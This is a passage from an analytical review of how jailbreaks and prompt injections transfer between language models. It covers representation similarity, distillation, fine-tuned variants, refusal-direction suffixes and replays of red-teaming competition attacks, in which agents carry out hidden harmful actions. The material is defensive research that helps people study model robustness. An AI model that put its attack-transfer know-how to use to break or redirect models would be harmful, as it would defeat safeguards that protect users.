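The other half of the study asks whether the source is a better guide when the two models are alike. To measure likeness, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and compared which 100 others each model represented most similarly to each one. If G_A is the set of all links from a prompt to its 100 neighbours in model A, and G_B the set in model B, the similarity of the two models is

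m(A, B) = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

that is, the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If the models agree on 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Values above 0.5, which require agreement on about 67 neighbours, were rare.

Similarity is the same in both directions, so Angell and colleagues averaged the two AUROCs for each pair of models, which left 190 distinct pairs. No very similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Angell and colleagues called the overall correlation loose. It was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs.

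*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers some support from a different kind of attack, which manipulates a model's internal representations directly. These attacks jailbroke the language models they targeted but failed on others. Among models that also handle images, such attacks did transfer between two models whose representations were similar enough.

Similarity itself may not drive the correlation. Models from the same family were more similar to each other, and they often share training data, possibly including safety data. Angell acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for something else. A correlation that held when only pairs from different families were counted would be better evidence. Angell and colleagues also measured similarity about 80% of the way through each model's layers because that depth predicted transfer best, which makes the correlation look somewhat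 stronger than it would on new models.

At the talk, a listener pointed out that a model before and after refusal training would have almost the same representations of harmless prompts but refuse very differently. Angell agreed that such counterexamples were possible. The copy of Llama-2 that Meade and colleagues trained on the chat version's answers may be close to such a counterexample, though they didn't measure its similarity to the chat version. Because these observations can't establish cause and effect, Angell and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they used further training to make the models in some pairs more alike.

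Averaging the two directions can also hide differences between them. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, prompts built on a small Llama-3.2 model worked better on a small Qwen-2.5 model than the reverse. A difference in defences can explain this, though a symmetric measure of similarity can't, since Qwen was also the easier of the two to attack with prompts built on the model itself.

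### What a fixed set leaves out

In Angell and colleagues' matrix, the "source" is the model whose results they used to predict the other model's results. They didn't build the prompts on it. This has an advantage over most transfer studies, because the source gets no benefit from tuning and both models face exactly the same test. But the matrix therefore mainly shows whether models are vulnerable to the same existing prompts, which isn't quite the same as whether an attack made for one model works on another.

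The difference between fixed and tuned prompts matters most when strength on the source model is used to predict transfer. A prompt from a fixed set that is strong on the source may well be a good prompt in general, while one tuned on the source may be strong only because it is overfitted to that model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor transfer of tuned prompts to overfitting, which Zou and colleagues also suspected late in their search. Strength could therefore predict transfer well for existing prompts and less well for newly tuned ones.

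Old prompts can also make a model look safer than it is. In a discussion under *Jailbreak steering generalization*, an Alignment Forum post, the researchers said their attacks had worked only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B because they had reused existing prompts without tuning them to that model or to their requests. After they built new prompts, their results were in line with those of other effective jailbreaks.

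### Easy and hard requests

The same prompts may also work on two models because some requests are easy to get answered on any model. Suppose that half of 100 requests are easy and half are hard. On either model, attacks succeed 80% of the time for the easy requests and 10% of the time for the hard ones. Within each group, success on one model is unrelated to success on the other.

| Requests | Success on the source | Success on the target | Success on the target after success on the source |
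|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50 hard | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All 100 | 45% | 45% | 72% |

Success on the source seems to raise the chance of success on the target from 45% to 72% across all the requests, but it makes no difference within each group. If strength were measured from a single response per prompt, the AUROC would be about 0.75. Averaging ten responses would strengthen this misleading result, raising the AUROC to about 0.85, because it shows more clearly which requests are easy.

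Requests do seem to differ this much in practice. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* covers 100 requests, with 100 attack prompts built for each, and some requests were consistently more vulnerable than others on the same model. Similarity in meaning between the request a prompt was built for and the one it was tried on explained at most 5% of the variation in success. Also allowing for differences among individual requests and among individual attack prompts raised this to between 61% and 79%. These calculations included requests that a model answers without any attack, which probably adds to the differences between requests.

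Request difficulty is a bigger problem for the finding about strength than for the finding about similarity. If some requests are easy on all 20 models, AUROC rises for every pair, which doesn't explain why it is higher for similar pairs. Difficulty could explain that only if similar models also have more easy requests in common. This is plausible for models from the same family, whose developers may have given the same topics the most safety training.

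Errors by the judge can have a similar effect, because the same judge scored both models. If it tends to give high scores to harmless answers to a particular request, attacks using that request will appear to succeed on both models. Using the highest of ten scores makes these false successes more common. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly gives 2% of harmless responses a score of 0.5 or more would record a success for about 18% of prompts that never produced a harmful answer.

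Comparing prompts within each request would remove the effect of request difficulty. All 33 prompts for a request ask for the same thing, so a researcher can check whether those that succeeded on the target were stronger on the source than those that failed. Averaging this over the requests gives an AUROC, which would be 0.5 in the example with easy and hard requests. Requests on which all 33 prompts succeed, or none do, must be excluded. This method also cancels any leniency that the judge shows towards a particular request, but not leniency towards the style of answer that a particular strategy produces.

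If the AUROC within requests stayed high, a strategy's strength on the source would be a useful guide to whether to try it on the target. Even then, the two models might share no special weakness, because some strategies may be better on every model. Others work on only some models, such as a role-play prompt that Angell said works extremely well on roughly three to six of the 20 models and poorly on the rest. It accounts for 313 of the 10,329 prompts, and these largely succeed or fail together, so the set contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. To find a weakness specific to two models, a researcher would have to look for combinations of strategy and request that succeed on both more often than expected from how well that strategy and that request do in general. If shared representations cause transfer, this excess should be larger for more similar pairs of models.

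## Experiments that change how source and target are related

Models from one family usually share a developer, an architecture, much of their training text and the same kind of safety training. Sometimes one was trained starting from another's weights. If prompts transfer well within a family, any of these could be the reason. Adding more existing models to a transfer matrix doesn't help much, because the same features keep occurring together. To find the cause, a researcher has to change how two models are related, preferably in one respect at a time and without changing how safe the target is.

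### Training the source to imitate the target

Angell and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. The student was the source and the teacher was the target. Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B from Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B from Gemma-2 27B. The teachers answered only harmless instructions. The training data also included refusals that each student had generated before distillation, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

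Each student's representations of harmless prompts became more like its teacher's. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma and Qwen pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two, mostly early in training. When teacher and student came from the same family, similarity barely changed, perhaps because such models already have much in common.

Transfer also improved after distillation for all three pairs in two tests, wherever the team set the cut-off for a strong prompt. In the first test, the team took its fixed set of prompts, kept those that were strong on the student, and averaged their highest scores on the teacher. In the second, it built new prompts on each student before and after distillation.

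The target never changes in this experiment, so its safety level can't explain the improvement. In the test with existing prompts, the prompts don't change either, and distillation changes only which of them count as strong on the student. Distillation therefore makes the student a better predictor of which existing prompts work on its teacher.

But that could happen without any special likeness between the two. Suppose the training made the student harder to jailbreak, for instance because it included examples of refusals. Fewer prompts would then pass the cut-off, and those that did would be stronger and probably work well on most models. Researchers could check this by trying the selected prompts on a third model, or by training a second student on an unrelated teacher's answers and seeing whether it predicts the original target just as well. The 2025 paper describes neither check. The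 new prompts also came from the "best" version of each distilled student, which would favour distillation too if "best" meant best at transfer.

It's also unclear whether similarity itself causes transfer. Distillation raised both, but not in step. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. Distillation may also have given the student its teacher's phrasing and formatting habits, either of which could make a prompt more likely to work on both models.

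All three teachers were open models, and the team used only one training setup and one method for building new prompts. In principle, the approach also works for closed models whose origins are unknown, because it needs only their answers to harmless questions. Vicuna is an unplanned example of such distillation, since it was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The distillation experiment makes it more plausible that this training helped Zou and colleagues' prompts work on GPT models, but testing this properly would require a version of Vicuna trained without the ChatGPT data.

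### Fine-tuned models and their parents

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open model on their own data. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weaknesses. They took released chat models from several families and made five variants of each, two fine-tuned on general instructions, two on coding tasks and one on maths problems. (The paper calls the parents "pretrained", but they had already had safety training.) The researchers then used Zou and colleagues' search method to build prompts for 250 requests on each parent, and tried these prompts on the variants. Prompts from a variant's own parent consistently transferred better than prompts from other parents.

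The most striking results come from a newer attack that the team designed. On variants of Llama-2-7B, prompts developed on their parent model succeeded 54% to 69% of the time, while prompts developed on five other parent models succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. The gap is probably larger than shared ancestry alone would produce, because the attack uses other variants of the source model to find prompts that transfer to models derived from it.

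The same study contains a comparison without this problem. As one of their baselines, Tan and colleagues built prompts jointly on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, which is itself a descendant of Llama-2, and tried them on variants of eight parents. They also ran the search directly on each variant, which gives a rough idea of how easy it is to attack. These are the average success rates over the five variants, in per cent:

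| Parent of the variants | Prompts from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | Direct attack on the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40.2 | 47.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 19.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 9.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.8 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 9.8 | 65.0 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 21.8 | 70.2 |

The second row is the most informative because Llama-2-13B has the same developer, training text and general safety procedure as Llama-2-7B, but different weights. Its variants are harder to attack directly, but not by nearly enough to explain the fall from 40.2% to 0.6%. Meade and colleagues found a similar result for two sizes of Llama-2. Together, these results suggest that, for this kind of attack, being derived from the same weights matters much more than belonging to the same family.

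Even so, variants inherit only some of their parent's weakness. When the team used the older search to build prompts on the parent alone, the success rate on the variants was between about a third and just over half of the rate for direct attacks, depending on the parent.

The team defines its transfer rate as the share of all attempts that succeed on both models (B in the formula for the conditional transfer rate). This can't exceed the source's own success rate, so a parent that is hard to attack will look like a poor source. For the four parents with published counts, the search succeeded on between 88 and 107 of the 250 requests, so their upper limits are similar. The counts aren't fully reliable, because for two DeepSeek variants, more prompts were reported to work on both models than on the parent alone.

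Tan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the parent's representations of prompts to predict whether each prompt would transfer to a variant. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy reached around 75% or more in the deeper layers. They conclude that the parent's representations already contain information about transfer. But any prompt that fails on the parent counts as non-transferable by definition, and 162 of the 250 failed on Llama-2-7B. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising which prompts work on the parent, without detecting anything specific to transfer.

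The experiment used the same fine-tuning data and settings for every parent, and both parents and variants almost always refused plain harmful requests. But each variant inherits its parent's weights, architecture and safety training together, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects. The fine-tuning was also light, with a single pass through harmless data. A company that trains for longer or adds its own safety training may end up with a model that is less like its parent.

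The finding applies to closed products only if the attacker knows which open model they came from. An attacker could try to infer the parent model from which prompts transfer best, but Llama-2 prompts also succeeded about a fifth of the time on DeepSeek and Baichuan2 variants, which aren't related to Llama-2.

### Models that differ only by chance

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* comes closest to a randomised experiment. The researchers trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training images, changing only the random seed. Attacks on an image's pixels worked on the other classifiers nearly as often as on the one they were made on. Attacks on the numbers inside one network mostly failed on the others, so sharing an architecture and training data was not enough for these internal attacks to transfer.

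A small model shows how this can happen. Let one network compute

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, and w turns that representation into an output. Let a second network use the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input does the same damage to both. But if an attacker adds δ directly to the representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. When Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging change of a given size for the first network, the damage to the second averages zero. Its typical size, relative to the damage to the first, is

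√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of dimensions. With 3,000 dimensions, that is about 1.5%.

A text jailbreak changes the input, so on this account it can transfer between models with quite different internals if they react to text in the same way. This is consistent with Angell and colleagues' attribution of transfer to shared representations, because their measure of similarity depends only on which prompts are neighbours, and a rotation leaves neighbours unchanged. If Q is a rotation, the two networks in the example have a similarity of 1 by that measure, even though an internal attack on one would do almost nothing to the other.

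The researchers then tested how common ancestry affects transfer between language models. They fine-tuned one small Llama-3 model on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. They attacked these with soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. The attacks transferred consistently among the 13 models, often with the same success rate as on the source, whereas transfer between independently developed models was not consistent. The average cosine similarity of the representations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, was above 0.9 for pairs of related models and below 0.05 for independent pairs.

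So a shared starting point appears to make attacks transfer when shared data and architecture didn't, although this conclusion combines a result on image classifiers with one on language models. The evidence may also be rather weak, because 800 steps of fine-tuning change a model very little. The success of soft prompts also varied a lot with the random seed, and soft prompts don't apply directly to closed models, which accept only inputs such as text and images from users.

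### Changing the prompt instead of the models

If variants inherit a weakness, it would help to know what exactly they inherit. One candidate comes from *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, where the researchers kept the models as they were and looked at what adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) do inside them. They used a known feature called the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. For each suffix they calculated

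push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

where v is the refusal direction, a is the model's internal state for the plain request, and a′ is its state once the suffix is there. A large push means that the suffix has moved the model away from refusing.

In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests other than the one they came from. This analysis also accounted for differences among requests and among suffixes. The team tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. Push helped to predict which suffixes from Llama-3.2 worked on Qwen-2.5, but nothing predicted success in the other direction, probably because so few suffixes transferred.

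The team also changed the search to favour push. On Llama-3.2, the success rate across a set of requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% with the best of six settings. This is some evidence that push causes success, but picking the best setting afterwards inflates the result. The test also covered transfer between requests on one model, not transfer between models.

Ancestry could matter because harmless fine-tuning leaves the refusal direction mostly intact, in which case a suffix that pushes the parent away from refusing should do the same to its variants. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation. A direct test would alter that direction in a variant and check whether attack prompts made on the parent stop working on it. The test requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders couldn't run it on a closed model.

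### Swapping one component

When a system has several parts, experimenters can get a cleaner design by swapping one part and keeping the rest. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) uses this design with image attacks rather than text jailbreaks. An attack succeeds if a barely visible change to a picture makes the system give a wrong answer.

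In one of their experiments, the system answers questions about pictures. The language model and the part that connects it to the visual encoder are always the same, and only the encoder changes. One encoder is the ordinary CLIP. The other three (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP) are versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further to resist altered images. Wang and colleagues used only pictures that every system had answered correctly before the attack, so that no system's ordinary mistakes counted as successes. The success rates, in per cent, were:

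| Encoder in the source | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Where source and target have the same encoder, the attack is direct. Direct attacks on FARE succeed only 13.8% of the time, so a transfer rate of 11.8% is nearly as high as the direct rate. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each transfer rate by the direct rate on the same target, whereas the transfer ratio divides it by the rate on the source. By their measure, transfer among the three hardened encoders is 43% to 91% of the direct rate, and transfer from CLIP to any of them is at most 4% of it.

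Differences in architecture can't explain this, since all four encoders share the same design. In a separate test with two image classifiers of identical architecture, one ordinary and one hardened, the basic attack transferred from the ordinary classifier to the hardened one 0.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a direct attack.

Keeping the other parts fixed makes the comparison fair, but it also gives the attacker an exact copy of most of the target. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed the classifier and swapped the purifier, a filter that cleans the picture first. Their attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight purifiers and an unprotected classifier, and 87.6% of the time against the unprotected classifier alone. Some of the success against the purifiers may therefore come from knowing the classifier. They reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee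 transfer, and their results against DiffPure, a strong purifier, support this. With the same classifier in both cases, pictures prepared with a simple filter succeeded 7.4% of the time, and those prepared with a better stand-in succeeded 63.6% of the time. But both rates could be much lower against a closed system with an unknown classifier.

CLIP is the parent of the three hardened encoders, and attacks built on it almost never work on them. Tan and colleagues found the opposite for language models, where the parent was the best source. The most obvious difference is that the encoders were later trained to resist attacks, while the language models were later trained to do harmless tasks. Shared ancestry may therefore lead to transfer only if later training doesn't remove the inherited weaknesses. Images and text could differ in this respect, but it would be easy to check by making two variants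 of one open language model, one with harmless data and one with adversarial training, and trying jailbreaks built on the parent on both. If the hardened variant resisted them, knowing a closed model's parent would be of little use without also knowing how its developer trained it afterwards.

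## Replaying attacks collected in public red-teaming competitions

Most of the prompts in these experiments came from automated searches on open models. People can also write attacks by hand and aim them at the leading closed models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, collects such attacks through public red-teaming competitions, in which people attack systems to find their weaknesses. Participants choose from scenarios that each have a harmful goal, and compete for prizes by reaching that goal on models whose names they can't see. Gray Swan saves the successful attacks and reruns a sample of them on every model. The results form a transfer matrix, where each row shows the results for attacks that broke one model.

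Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argue in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that competitions are valuable because real attackers keep finding new attacks and tailor them to their targets. But the organisers don't control which attacks people make, and transfer rates depend heavily on which attacks are collected.

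### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models across 44 scenarios. Each model acted as an agent, a program that can take actions such as sending emails or looking up records, and the attacker had to make it break one of its rules. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent working as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. Some participants typed to the agent directly, while others used indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as web pages. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

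For the replay, the researchers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. The maximum was 4,840 (22 models × 44 scenarios × 5 attacks), so nearly every model must have supplied close to its full share. The researchers ran the attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the competition. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten queries, most models approached 100%, and with a hundred, most had failed in nearly every scenario. A hundred queries use nearly all of the roughly 107 attacks saved for each scenario.

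Attacks that had broken o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the widest range of other models, and the researchers concluded that attacks on more robust models transfer better. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Less robust models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source model.

The result for o3 is hard to interpret because o3 was added to the competition late, after participants had spent weeks finding out what worked on other models. The researchers warn that this may have inflated the success rate on o3. It may also have made o3 look like a better source of transferable attacks than it was, if many of the attacks that broke it had already worked on other models.

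For attacks that took several turns of conversation, the researchers replayed the saved conversation up to the agent's last turn, so the target started from a history in which another model had already given the earlier responses. This meant that a target that would have refused at the first turn could not do so.

### The 2026 study

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition limited to indirect attacks. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

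The team sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. It ran these 2,679 attacks once each on the 13 models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Four of the 15 models can't process images, so the team ran only 2,449 of the attacks on them.

Success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the replay, they ranged from 2.5% on Opus to 53% on Qwen3 VL. The replay rates are higher because of how the attacks were selected, not because the models had become weaker. The competition rate covers all attempts, including first drafts, experiments and near misses. Only about 3% of those attempts succeeded. The replay rate covers only saved attacks, each of which had already worked at least once on some model.

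Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they made about 68,000 submissions. The competition's own success rate is 3.2% if all attempts are counted but 12.8% if only submissions are.

Dziemian and colleagues tested each model on a set that included the attacks that had originally broken it, so the replay rate isn't a pure transfer rate either. This matters most for Opus, whose 2.5% rate means about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks that originally broke Opus worked on it again, so at least 22 of the 67 weren't transfers. Of the 2,635 attacks outside those 44, at most about 1.7% worked on Opus.

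The ranking of the models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest attack success rate in the competition, but its rate in the replay (45%) was lower than that of Qwen3 VL or Nova 1 Premier (51%). Its competition rate included scenarios in which the agent operated a computer, where attacks on it succeeded 16.2% of the time. Three of the other 12 models didn't face those scenarios.

### What it means to be the source

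In these matrices, an attack's source is any model it broke, which may not be the model it was developed on, because participants could try the same attack on several models. Suppose someone develops a successful attack on Gemini and then uses it to break Opus too. The attack can then enter the collection under both models. When the team replays the Opus copy on Gemini, the matrix records a transfer from Opus to Gemini, although the attack actually transferred from Gemini to Opus.

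Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants could adapt a successful attack for other models, and that this may inflate the transfer rates. They removed exact duplicates only within the same model and scenario. A single participant contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks covering 21 scenarios and nine models. One skilled person with a good template can therefore supply attacks for many cells of the matrix. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

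Effort also varied between models. Participants made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues still think the differences in robustness are real, since most models had between 130 and 160 attackers and the number of attackers wasn't clearly related to the success rate. This is reasonable evidence, but a headcount doesn't measure the attackers' skill or persistence. In the replay, the limit of nine attacks per scenario reduces the effect of extra effort on weak models, which reach the limit quickly. More effort on Opus would probably have added attacks to the replay, perhaps of different kinds.

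### Rerunning attacks on their own source

The diagonal of the matrix shows how often attacks worked again on the model they had already broken. Many failed when replayed. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates of at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, and describe Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL as similar. They ran each attack only once per model and warn that such results can be unreliable.

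Attacks fail on a rerun partly because some of them succeeded by luck the first time. Suppose that of 1,000 attempts on a model, 20 are good attacks that work 80% of the time and the other 980 are poor ones that work 1% of the time. On the first try, about 16 good attacks and 10 poor ones succeed, and these 26 go into the collection. On a second try, about 13 of the good ones succeed and almost none of the poor ones. The rerun success rate is about 50%, even though each attack works either 80% or 1% of the time.

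Now suppose a second model reacts to each of these attacks exactly as the first does. The transfer rate to that model would also be 50%. Someone who compared it with 100% would conclude that half of the attacks had failed to transfer, even though changing the model had made no difference. The diagonal is the right baseline because it includes the same loss from lucky successes. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of the attacks in Gray Swan's arena transfer to other models. The top of that range could mean moderate or perfect transfer, depending on how often the attacks still worked on their own source models.

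A transfer rate can be compared with the source's or the target's cell on the diagonal. Comparing it with the source's cell shows how much success the attacks lose on another model. The target's cell gives the success rate of attacks already known to break the target, much like the direct rate that Wang and colleagues divide by in their image experiments. For the attacks that broke Opus, the source's cell is at least 50%, and the rates on the other models are 44% to 81%. At most a few of these attacks seem to work less well on other models, and on some targets they probably worked better than on Opus.

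This baseline works only if the team judges the rerun in the same way as the original attack. In the 2025 competition, rule-based programs or panels of three language models judged the original attacks, and participants could appeal. A single model, o4-mini, judged the replays. It could therefore score some attacks as failures on the rerun even if the agent behaved the same way.

### How the mix of attacks changes a ranking

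The 2,679 attacks in the 2026 study are unevenly spread across source models, with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Opus. The seven models outside the more robust Claude, GPT and Grok families account for 70% of the total. An overall replay rate therefore mostly measures how well a target resists attacks that broke less robust models.

The mix can decide which of two targets looks safer. In this invented case, 90 attacks come from a weak source and 10 from a strong one, and neither target is a source:

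| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the 90 attacks from the weak source | 20% | 30% |
| Success of the 10 attacks from the strong source | 80% | 40% |
| Average with equal weight per attack | 26% | 31% |
| Average with equal weight per source | 50% | 35% |

X looks safer if each attack counts equally, but Y looks safer if each source does. Both averages are correct. The first is the chance that a random attack from this collection works. The second is the chance for an attack from a randomly chosen source, which prevents weak models from dominating merely because people broke them more often. However, it also gives the few attacks from the strong source nine times as much weight each, so one lucky success can change the average a lot. The 2025 collection largely avoids this problem because its sources supplied nearly equal numbers of attacks.

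Neither average describes an attacker who tries everything and needs only one success. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that shows text to an agent as an image, researchers pooled attacks from hired experts and automated methods and replayed them on six models. They counted each of 45 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal as broken if any attack worked. Adding copies of an attack that always fails would lower an average, but it doesn't lower the share of pairs broken. However, this share is comparable between targets only when they face the same pool, and it doesn't show whether one attack works or all of them do.

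### Why attacks on strong models transfer better

Transfer in the 2026 study was strikingly asymmetric. The 44 attacks that broke Opus worked on 44% to 81% of tries on every other model, though the small sample makes these figures uncertain. Attacks that broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked 12% to 69% of the time on the other models. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet and 0% on Opus.

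Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models often rely on simpler tricks.

A simpler explanation is that strong models act as a filter, as GPT-5 may have done in the benchmark of web agents. Suppose attacks differ only in strength, and each model falls to any attack above a certain strength. Of 1,000 attacks, all break the weak model, 100 also break a middling one, and 10 break all three. The transfer matrix, in per cent, would be:

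| Source | Weak target | Middling target | Strong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Middling | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Strong | 100 | 100 | 100 |

This has the same lopsided shape as the real matrix, although nothing about the attacks differs except their strength.

Some asymmetry doesn't even need this assumption. If people had made the same attempts on both Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share that worked on both, B, would be the same whichever model we call the source. The conditional transfer rate C divides B by the source's success rate S, so

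C(Opus → Gemini) / C(Gemini → Opus) = S(Gemini) / S(Opus) = 8.5 / 0.5 = 17

Transfer from Opus to Gemini would be 17 times as high as transfer from Gemini to Opus, regardless of why some attacks work on both. Any two models with different success rates will show this kind of asymmetry if they share any successful attacks.

The actual matrix is more lopsided than this formula predicts, at least for Qwen3 VL. In the competition, attacks on Qwen succeeded less often than the 8.5% rate for Gemini, and attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on Qwen at least 44% of the time. If both models had received the same attempts, at least 2.6% of the 276 attacks that worked on Qwen, or about seven, should also have worked on Opus. The reported rate was 0%, which suggests that at most one did.

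But this doesn't show that the attacks differ in kind, because they also come from different scenarios. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, or at most 17 scenarios if the four pilot scenarios are included. The 276 attacks from Qwen include no more than nine per scenario, so at least 123 of them were aimed at goals that nobody reached on Opus during the competition. The scenarios where participants did break Opus may be easy on any model.

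The filter explanation isn't perfect either. If models differed only in how strong an attack they can withstand, attacks collected against Opus should work on every weaker model at least as often as on Opus itself. The lowest rate on another model was 44%, against at least 50% on Opus, but that gap could be as small as about three attacks and could easily be chance. The competition gives better evidence that a single scale can't fully describe how models resist attacks. Opus was easier to break when operating a computer (1.1%) than when using tools (0.6%), the reverse of the pattern across all models together.

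The filter and the choice of scenarios seem able to explain most of the asymmetry, and there is little evidence for a more fundamental weakness. The family of 63 similar attacks that spans nine models is consistent with the shared weakness in following instructions that Dziemian and colleagues suggest, but a single very strong template would also produce such a family.

A better test would take attacks from strong and weak source models in the same scenario and match them by how often they work on a third model over repeated runs. If the attacks from the strong source still did better on a fourth model, attack strength and scenario couldn't fully explain the difference. The competition's records should also show which model each participant was attacking when an attack first worked, so researchers could redo the matrix with the true sources.

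Dziemian (2026) says in Gray Swan's announcement of the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that attackers who crack the most robust model "likely crack everything". The matrix doesn't support this for individual attacks. Only 44% of the attacks collected against Opus worked on one of the other models, so at most 44% can have worked on all the other models in the replay.

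The strongest model is also not necessarily the best one to build attacks on. A thousand attempts on Opus yield about five successes, of which two to four would work on any given other model. A thousand attempts on a model with a 5% success rate yield 50 successes, and even if only a quarter of them transfer to the intended target, about 12 work. An attacker who wants to break a weak model may therefore do better to build attacks on a weak model, although attacks built on most other models are nearly useless against Opus.

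### Replaying old attacks on new models

Developers now use these collections to test models that didn't exist when people wrote the attacks. In the 2026 replay, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, one of two such models tested, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favors the newer model because 344 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the others would have been about 37%, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

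Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is more careful with this comparison. It uses 1,130 attacks from a competition with 28 scenarios, and warns that results for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable with the rest because both were in that competition. The benchmark includes only attacks that transferred well between models. This makes it a harder test with fewer attacks, but it also means the success rate doesn't estimate how often competition attacks transfer in general.

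Collections also go out of date. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, and a hundred attempts raised the rate to 63%. By June 2026, Anthropic was retiring the 2025 collection as its main benchmark because recent Claude models had come close to the best possible score. The models may have better general defences, but they may also have learnt to resist these particular attacks. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models and on open models so they can train defences, and withholds part of the data to keep later tests fair.

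A live competition can help distinguish these explanations, because attackers can change their approach when an old attack fails. In a one-week contest with 11 new scenarios, 0.19% of attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded, compared with 1.41% on Sonnet 4.6 and 3.08% on GPT-5.5. Since people were attacking Sonnet 5 directly, its low rate can't be only because it had learnt the old attacks.

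## Benchmarks that measure a target's safety with and without attack

To test whether attacks transfer better to weaker targets, a researcher has to measure each target's weakness without using the transfer results. The researcher can count how often each target refuses harmful requests with no attack added, attack every target directly with the same budget, or classify targets by their safety training. Ranking targets by transfer success rate doesn't meet this requirement, because it uses the transfer results.

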